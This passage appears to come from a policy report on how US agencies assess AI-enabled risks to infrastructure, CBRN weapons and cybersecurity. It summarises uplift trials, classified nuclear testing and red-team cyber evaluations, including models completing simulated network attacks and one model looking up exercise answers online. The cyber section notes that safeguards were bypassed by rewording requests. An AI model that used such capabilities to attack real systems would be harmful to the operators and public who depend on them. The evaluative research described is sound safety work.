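The same test result means something very different for other water companies. The table also includes a small company that can run its pumps by hand and a large one that supplies a city. All figures are invented.

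| Water company | Threat per year | Vulnerability | Consequence | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millbrook before the model | 2% | 30% | $20 million | $120,000 |
| Millbrook after the test result | 6% | 30% | $20 million | $360,000 |
| Millbrook after securing its remote access | 6% | 5% | $20 million | $60,000 |
| Small company with manual pumps, after the test result | 6% | 2% | $2 million | $2,400 |
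| City supplier, after the test result | 6% | 30% | $500 million | $9 million |

The risk to the city supplier is 3,750 times the risk to the small company, although the model and the threat are the same. Someone who saw only Tarn's report could not tell these cases apart. Millbrook can also bring its risk below the original level by securing its remote access, even though the threat has tripled and Tarn has not changed the model.

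The threat also depends on more than the test result. The analysts had to guess how many groups want to attack a water company, whether those groups can get the model without its safeguards, and whether a lack of skill had been stopping them. If most of the likely attackers are foreign intelligence services that could already break in, the threat might rise only to 2.2%, and Millbrook's expected loss to $132,000.

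Multiplying the three terms is also a simplification, because it assumes they are independent. Real attackers look for weak targets, so a company with poor security may face more attempts as well as a higher chance that each one succeeds. A model that finds a previously unknown flaw may raise both. The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses would be. Millbrook loses nothing in most years, but its chance of a $20 million disaster rises from 0.6% to 1.8% a year.

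### What the Government Accountability Office found

The sector agencies' first assessments did not contain the numbers needed for a calculation like this. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 17 assessments. These covered the 16 sectors and, separately, elections. GAO checked whether each assessment included six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk.

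| Activity | Assessments that fully included it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 of 17 | One did not list its sources or limits |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 of 17 | Only one gave the likelihood |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identifying ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One did not address this |
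| Matching those measures to risks | 0 of 17 | Ten did not attempt it |

GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability, which roughly corresponds to the first two terms in Millbrook's calculation. Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and possible harm, but without the likelihood an agency couldn't show which risks on its list, such as a poisoned water supply or a week of wrong bills, were most urgent. This also helps explain the last row of the table, since GAO thought agencies had trouble matching safeguards to risks partly because they had not worked out how large the risks were.

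The agencies attributed the shortcomings in their assessments to the 90-day deadline and a lack of data about a quickly changing technology. GAO put part of the blame on DHS because most of the agencies had followed DHS's guidance and template from late 2023, which did not ask them to assess the likelihood or the level of risk, or to match safeguards to particular risks.

CISA officials reasonably argued that there was little history to learn from. In January 2024, nobody could have given a reliable percentage for the likelihood of AI-assisted attacks on dams. But agencies can compare risks without exact figures, for example by ranking them or giving a range. In August 2024, CISA added percentages and rankings to its template, along with a section for matching safeguards to uses of AI. GAO found that the revised template still did not fully cover likelihood. CISA officials said the framework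 DHS issued in November did not cover it either.

GAO checked whether the assessments had the right parts, but did not report whether their judgements were correct. It also withheld the names of the sectors because the information could be sensitive, so the public can't tell which sector's assessment had no safeguards.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix its guidance and share it with all sector agencies. DHS agreed and promised to finish by 31 March 2025.

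### After January 2025

The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, but the duty to produce them ended when Trump revoked Biden's order that month. GAO's later updates do not mention a second round. A 2021 law still gives the sector agencies a general duty to assess risks to their sectors, and they can include AI in that work. But they no longer have a yearly deadline for AI, and nobody has to combine their findings.

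In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and DHS had moved the completion date to 31 March 2027, two years later than it had promised. DHS said it had paused work on a 2024 presidential memorandum about infrastructure security because of a wider review that Trump ordered in March 2025. It expected final guidance from that review in June 2026, but said agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out the changes. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, DHS was still about a year away from its target date for telling agencies how to estimate the likelihood of an AI-related attack.

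On 20 January 2025 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including those of the Board. The revocation of Biden's executive order also removed the instruction to have such a Board.

The guidelines and the framework were voluntary, so revoking the order made little immediate difference to the companies that used them. A water company can still follow the four steps. But the revocation ended the plan to turn the guidelines into binding rules. DHS had also intended to update the guidelines as AI changed, and advice from April 2024 is now old for operators who face models like Mythos.

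### CISA's directives since June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that would speed up the defence of civilian federal computer systems. It also required CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

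On 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. A binding operational directive is an instruction that civilian federal agencies have to follow. This one requires them to fix the most dangerous software flaws first, and one of CISA's reasons was that AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Agencies have to consider four factors:

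- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet;
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used;
- whether an attacker can exploit it automatically;
- how much control of the system an attacker would gain.

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), though some other accounts say all four must apply. Federal deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks. In certain cases, agencies must also check whether someone broke in before the patch was installed.

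CISA tried to keep the work manageable by letting agencies postpone less urgent repairs. At one civilian agency it analysed, about 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next regular update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, welcomed the clearer criteria but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to begin following the new process, so it is too early to know whether he was right.

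The directive is narrower than the sector assessments but easier to apply, because an agency can answer most of the questions by examining its own systems. The four factors cover parts of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A red-team result could change the answer to one of them by showing that a model can automatically exploit a flaw that used to require a skilled person. But the fourth factor measures control over a computer, not the effect on the people who depend on it, so a flaw in a reservoir's controls could get the same score as a flaw in a parking system. Fast patching also can't protect against a flaw that a model has discovered before a patch exists.

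Millbrook would not have to follow the directive, because CISA can't use it to give orders to water companies. CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to adopt the same practices, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence and government technology. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, passed the directive on to its members in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* and warned them to expect even less time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks. But FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, required its providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

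There is less evidence that small operators have gained access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order* reports that the day after Trump signed the order, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would soon offer access to an AI platform, but described it as for federal partners. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, objected that classified benchmarks, nondisclosure rules and early-access pilots would delay the models reaching the defenders who need them. Even with access, a water company with two computer technicians would probably need someone to run the model and fix what it found.

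In October 2026, CISA and the NSA also published voluntary guidance for developers on keeping models inside their test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on that subject.

Executive Order 14409 partly fills the gap that Biden left between model tests and infrastructure. CISA helps design the voluntary review of new models, and the head of the NSA must consult CISA's director when deciding which models the review covers. CISA knows the infrastructure operators, and it can now learn about a dangerous model before its release. It would still need to know which operators are exposed, and the order does not bring back the yearly assessments that could have provided that information.

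CISA's influence on the White House's newer work is less certain. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported on 5 October that the agency had no visible role in the President's AI task force, which is also studying infrastructure. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA already works with these companies every day, while the task force would have to build many of those relationships from scratch.

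## Assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

Anyone who assesses CBRN risks has to rely on indirect evidence. Testers can't let a model help someone make a weapon of mass destruction to see whether the weapon works, the way they can check within minutes whether a model has broken into a server.

In section 4.4 of his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, especially biological ones, and how AI could help counter them. DHS had to consult the Energy Department and the White House science office, and it was supposed to draw on experts from AI companies, universities and outside testing organisations. It then had to tell the President which types of model might pose a risk and recommend how to regulate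 or oversee their training, release and use.

### The 2024 report to the President

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a 24-page report in late April 2024, and DHS published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that her staff had spoken to every major developer of language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics, and had then repeatedly circulated their findings among other agencies. She didn't mention any tests by DHS. Consultation is a good way to learn what companies are doing about a risk, but it is weak evidence of how large the risk is, because the developers were a main source of information about their own models.

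Callahan said that AI had "not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier" and that DHS wanted safeguards in place before it did. DHS argued in the report that gaps in existing rules on biology and chemistry, combined with growing use of AI, could make both deliberate and accidental harm more likely. Access to a laboratory was still an obstacle for attackers, but DHS thought laboratories operated remotely over the internet could make access easier, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

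DHS also found that companies took very different approaches and did not all have access to people who understand chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Some had hired chemists and biologists, Callahan said, while others relied on their ordinary security staff. Among the main recommendations were:

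- a standard framework for outside tests before a model's release and for reports of hazards afterwards;
- standard test questions, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- training in CBRN threats for red teams whose members pass a background check or hold a security clearance;
- criteria for keeping the most sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that developers could use for training;
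- identity checks on customers of high-risk tools, and more oversight of remote laboratories.

DHS left others to write the questions and set the thresholds, and FedScoop couldn't tell from the report what they would involve. None of the recommendations was binding. Callahan wanted to start with standards for developers, then use existing laws, and go to Congress only once the remaining gaps were clear. She compared AI with online advertising in the early 2000s, when companies interpreted vague voluntary rules in their own ways and standards fell. She used the comparison to argue for precise standards, but she also said the advertising rules had no real enforcement, which was also true of DHS's proposals.

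The report recommended that the government give developers benchmarks for their own red-team tests rather than test private models itself. Four months later, Biden instead used his national security memorandum to direct several agencies to build classified tests.

The office that wrote the report no longer exists. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) shows that Congress divided the office's work among seven parts of the department in the 2026 budget. The staff who analyse CBRN risks moved to the Secretary's own office, where they share $57 million with a centre that monitors disease outbreaks. For 2027, the administration has proposed moving this work again, to a new office within CISA. That would put the assessment of infrastructure and CBRN risks in one agency, but moving the work twice in quick succession risks losing specialists.

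### Written questions and comparisons with experts

Assessors usually start with written questions, for example about why a laboratory procedure failed. They can put the same questions to every new model at little cost. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a virology test on which the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities.

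If a model does badly on a test even after testers have tried hard to get good answers, it probably can't teach anyone much about the subject. A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that the model has knowledge a beginner lacks, but not that a beginner would know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner using the model would have to write their own.

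A model's score is easier to interpret alongside experts' scores. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology with programming and require several steps with software tools, rather than just answers to questions. The leading models match or exceed the experts. In one laboratory check, a robot successfully carried out a routine DNA procedure using instructions written by a model. Such robots could make manual skills less important, although someone would still need to own or rent one.

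An "expert level" score can sound more impressive than it is. In several of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, whereas in practice experts have weeks and a team. *ABC-Bench* compared models with only a few experts on some tasks, so a model's exact rank among them is uncertain.

### Trials on paper and on computers

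Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have access to a model with people who have only the internet. Most studies have used written plans or computer tasks instead of laboratory work.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

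This is a large effect, though it depends heavily on a few people. Ten participants did all the work on six of the eight sets of tasks, while the other 47 usually did one programming task each. The study also measures how well people answer questions, and someone can answer a question about a laboratory method without being able to carry it out.

Planning trials have found less benefit from using models. The RAND Corporation had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights that covered all four CBRN domains. Non-experts wrote attack plans, and specialists graded them without knowing who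 had used a model. Some plans written with a model's help received ratings equivalent to expert instruction. But the researchers confirmed material uplift, meaning a significant improvement over public tools, only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without adding much to what people could find elsewhere.

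In the Amazon trial, researchers tested whether a model helps people write a plan from scratch by comparing separate groups with and without a model. They also tested whether a model helps people improve an existing plan by having one group write a plan without a model on the first day and revise it with one on the second. No group revised its plan without a model, so the extra time could explain some of any improvement on the second day. Specialists graded the plans in both tests by guessing whether they would work.

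### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about practical work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, from measuring liquids to producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

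The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. One more success in the group with models would have made the rates nearly identical, so the trial gives no reason to think that the models made people worse at the tasks.

The trial also gives little reason to rule out a benefit. The researchers had planned for about 14 successes without models and 31 with them, but the tasks were much harder than they or outside forecasters expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models doubled the odds of success.

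Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it (interval 15% to 52%). The probability that the effect is positive is about 86%, based on these data. The results support a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using these models.

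Other results were similar. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and people who used them more did no better on the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

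The trial could underestimate today's risk, since the models are now more than a year old and people have become better at using them. It could also overestimate the risk, because the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants never had to carry out the whole process. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, provided part of the funding and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

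Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation and found a much larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes this contrast as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures correct answers and the other measures completed tasks. Still, a developer that runs only computer-based tests could easily overestimate how much its model would help a beginner.

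### Trials with newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this kind with models released in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the American developer Reflection, describes a small planning trial with a newer model, Beam. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to succeed. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

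Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model, rather than with the internet. That baseline makes sense for a company deciding whether to release its model, because anyone can already use Kimi K3, but it is wrong for a government because it can hide a cumulative increase in risk. If five successive models each make people 20% more likely to succeed than the previous one did, every developer can report a small change, but the last model gives about two and a half times the original chance of success. Officials need at least one comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

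Laboratory trials will probably always lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, while a review before release may last only 30 days. An agency could instead repeat a trial like this every year on the best available models and use quick computer tests in between to look for sudden jumps in capability.

### From uplift to a judgement about threat

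As with attacks on infrastructure, the threat also depends on how many people might try and what obstacles they would still face. The table uses invented figures for biological attacks over ten years. It applies the laboratory trial's estimate to a whole attack, which is a large simplification because an attack involves many tasks and a model may help with only some of them.

| Situation | Groups that try | Chance of success for each | Expected successful attacks |
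|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10 | 0.10% | 0.010 |
| AI, low end of the interval (0.74×) | 10 | 0.07% | 0.007 |
| AI, central estimate (1.42×) | 10 | 0.14% | 0.014 |
| AI, high end of the interval (2.62×) | 10 | 0.26% | 0.026 |
| AI, central estimate, and more groups try | 30 | 0.14% | 0.043 |

The number of groups that attempt an attack affects the risk most, and no trial measures it. A model that makes an attack look feasible could lead more people to attempt one even if it hardly improved their chances of success. Intelligence agencies and the police know more about such people than any AI company does, so the government has to make at least this part of the judgement.

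Small probabilities matter when the harm could be enormous. If a successful attack killed a million people, the rise from 0.010 to 0.014 expected attacks would mean about 4,000 more expected deaths over the decade. Officials have to consider the probability and the death toll together, because the risk can seem negligible to someone who looks only at the percentages and large enough to justify stopping the model's release to someone who looks only at the deaths. The uncertainty in the inputs is also far larger than the difference between the two rows.

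The attackers' expertise also matters. All these trials recruited people with little relevant expertise, but a trained biologist can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields they don't know well. Experts are far fewer than beginners, but each would start much closer to success. Anthropic's separate levels for people with basic training and for expert teams reflect this difference, and a trial with beginners is relevant mainly to the lower level.

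Attackers also need materials, equipment, money and time. Biden's order tried to make dangerous materials harder to get by encouraging companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their orders and customers. It also told DHS to design stress tests for this screening and report the results every year. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order, and in May 2025 he told the White House science office to revise or replace the screening rules. Screening matters for assessing AI because the same model is more dangerous when DNA sellers don't screen orders.

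### Why the government tests for nuclear risks

DHS's public report contained relatively little on radiological and nuclear weapons because, Callahan explained, the Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on them. The Amazon trial later confirmed uplift only in the radiological domain, where the government has published least about its own assessment.

A company can hire virologists to write test questions from published research, but it can't do the same for nuclear weapon design because many of the answers are classified. Even a list of good questions could show an outsider which details matter. The Amazon trial avoided much of this problem because its nuclear scenario, unlike the chemical and biological ones, left out producing the weapon.

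The most important tests therefore have to take place inside the government. Biden's order required the Energy Department to develop safeguards, as well as testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what models could do. The department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting in 2024 but has not published the results.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that its work with NNSA had produced a safeguard, a classifier program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's question about power stations. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it was allowed to disclose. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial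 prompts. It caught about 95% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it made some mistakes, such as flagging conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East.

This approach is a useful example for other subjects where the government has information it can't share. But the classifier reduces a risk without measuring it, and outsiders can't tell from its accuracy whether Claude could produce dangerous information in the first place. It also works only when people use the model through Anthropic's own systems, so it offers no protection for models with published weights.

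Nuclear weapons may be less of a worry than biological ones when the attacker is a small group, because the material for a nuclear bomb is rare and closely guarded, and advice from a chatbot doesn't change that. A government with its own nuclear programme might gain more from a capable model, but trials with non-experts don't measure that.

### The National Academies and specialised biological models

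The trials tested general-purpose chatbots. Biological design tools, which predict or propose proteins and DNA sequences, could help an expert create something new rather than help a beginner repeat something known. Biden's order had the Defense Department commission a study of these risks from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government. The study also had to consider whether training models on biological data that the government owns or funds could be dangerous.

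The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. They concluded that existing AI tools could help design fairly simple things, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. The main limit was a lack of suitable data, and someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory. They advised the government to watch for new datasets that could remove the data limit, and to reassess the risk if any appeared.

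Part of this conclusion soon needed updating. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used the Arc Institute's Evo models to design complete viruses, several of which worked. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the models' original training data. The result doesn't show that a model could design a human virus, which is much more complicated. But existing tools were closer to the worrying capability than they had seemed six months earlier.

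DHS had already recommended keeping the most sensitive data out of public training sets. This works well for specialised models, which learn from particular collections that governments and universities often control. But it could hinder vaccine researchers who use the same data, and it works only for data that isn't already public. DHS also wanted more finely graded rules for releasing source code and weights. A developer could then, for example, publish a paper and offer supervised access to the model without letting everyone download it.

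No such rules followed at the federal level. The lower reporting threshold for biological models ended with Biden's order, the 2026 federal review selects models by their cyber ability, and the three state laws cover only general-purpose models. A company could train a biological design tool far more capable than any that exists today without having to tell the federal government or any of the three states.

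## Assessing cyber risks

Testers can check whether a model can hack by letting it attack a vulnerable computer. But a test system is usually an easier target than a real bank or hospital, where staff and software watch for intruders, so officials still have to judge how well a high-scoring model would do against real systems.

### Isolated exercises, real software and simulated networks

Isolated exercises are the simplest tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, has 96 tasks of this general kind at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of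 Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A model that solves an exercise has a skill that attackers need, but a real attack requires using many skills in the right order. Testers also have to read the record of each attempt, because a solved exercise may show very little about a model's ability to hack. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a public exercise by finding the answer online.

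These exercises are also becoming too easy for the best models. AISI uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that testers more widely are moving towards more realistic environments because existing tests are becoming too easy.

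Other tests use real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a vulnerable version of the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. An attacker is in much the same position on the day a software maker publishes a patch, because the patch shows where the flaw was.

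Finding a flaw is harder without such a hint. The security firm Irregular tests this by giving models a goal against current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the medium ones it succeeded at 30%, compared with 15%. Success on these tests is worrying for everyone who uses the software, though an attacker still has to reach a machine that runs it. A company may keep that machine off the internet, or notice the intruder before they do any damage.

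A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to cross from one computer to the next. An early mistake can block everything that follows. This test comes closest to a real break-in because the model has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from failures. A range with no defenders can still be much easier than a real network.

### The 32-step attack

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

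In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range involves computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack a power station.

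Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a true rate between about 26% and 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, with a true rate of about 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 26% of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is another reason to believe it is better.

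AISI also warns that its ranges have no active defenders, lack common security tools and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests may also underestimate what the models can do, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at that limit.

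More models have since finished the attack. In a joint assessment published in July and updated in August, CAISI and AISI reported that four publicly released closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) had finished it (CAISI, 2026). The best two finished 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished one.

### A test on a defended system

AISI got some evidence from a defended system by letting models attack a copy of its own research platform, which had the same defences as the original but no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a way to do this by combining five separate steps, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed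 it.

A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the models' activity as a security event. A more advanced one identified some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on another user's access rights. The study covers only one organisation, whose staff weren't trying to stop the attack as it happened. But it suggests that a company can be vulnerable even with some defences, and that the quality of its monitoring matters a great deal.

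### CAISI's scores

CAISI has faced criticism for no longer publishing its research, but in July 2026 it released a detailed report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The report compares GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with three American models on two cyber tests. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws and scores a model by the share of possible milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

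| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

The two tests rank different models first, so an official who used only one could draw the wrong conclusion. An overall score can also hide whether a model reached the most serious milestone, which is being able to run any program on the target. In the later joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever reaching that milestone, while the strongest models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The milestone matters much more than the overall score when assessing the danger to hospitals.

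### What an analyst would look for

At a success rate of 30%, an attacker who can make five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. If defenders permanently shut the attacker out after half of all failed attempts, his overall chance of success would be at most about 46%, even with no other limit on his attempts. Tests on an undefended range can't measure this effect, which is one reason AISI is building ranges with active defences.

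The cost of each attempted attack determines who can afford to keep trying. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6. If a model at that price succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each completed attack would cost about $283 on average. If the same work took a human expert 20 hours, it would cost $4,000 at $200 an hour. Even a model no better than the expert could change the threat, because a criminal group could afford to attack many more targets.

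An analyst also needs to know how much people helped the model. In the ranges, testers told the model to attack and gave it network access, but it then worked alone. If an expert has to correct a model every few minutes, the number of experts limits the number of attacks. When AISI tested its own platform, asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up but took the most time overall, because experienced engineers had to check many exaggerated or false reports. Letting the model try to break in produced fewer but more conclusive reports.

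Testers can run a model with its safeguards on or off, depending on what they want to measure. A test with all safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but not what a thief could do with stolen weights. To measure what the American models could do, CAISI switched off their system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests. It left in place the refusals trained into the models themselves, so the scores may be slightly too low.

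Safeguards can also depend on how someone words a request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI tried but never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for a working attack without stating a harmful purpose. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have made GLM-5.2 look much safer than it is.

In Homeland Security's calculation of threat, vulnerability and consequence, these results mainly help officials estimate the threat.

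### How soon open models catch up

Defenders have until an open model matches a closed one to prepare, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and run it privately.

In July 2026, AISI measured the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On AISI's isolated tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. On its cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

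How far Kimi K3 trails Anthropic's models depends on the measure. Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July, about 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both models have finished the 32-step attack, so measured by a single success, K3 was little more than three months behind. But K3 finished it in only one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, barely more than Opus 4.6 in February, which put it about five months behind by average progress.

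If the gap of 4 to 7 months holds, an open model as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat such a large jump, and neither institute appears to have published a test showing that one has done so. Lower prices could make open models more dangerous once they catch up. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro is much less capable on the ranges.

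### The same flaw for attackers and defenders

Someone protecting a company's software and someone planning to break into it can ask a model for almost the same thing. Both want to know where the flaws are and which ones matter, and a defender may also need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Refusing all such requests would make a model safer if a criminal used it, but much less useful to defenders such as hospitals. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, advises firms to weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess cyber risks.

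Cyber ability is also hard to separate from a model's other abilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks it is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. Developers who make a model better at programming will therefore probably make it better at hacking too.

The benefit of discovering a software flaw goes largely to whoever acts first. If the software's maker hears about the flaw early, it can write a patch before anyone attacks. But customers then have to install the patch, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Cybersecurity Dive, citing the security firm Mandiant, reports that in March 2026 patches came an average of seven days after attackers could exploit the flaw. Giving defenders early access to a model helps only if they can also fix the flaws they find with it.

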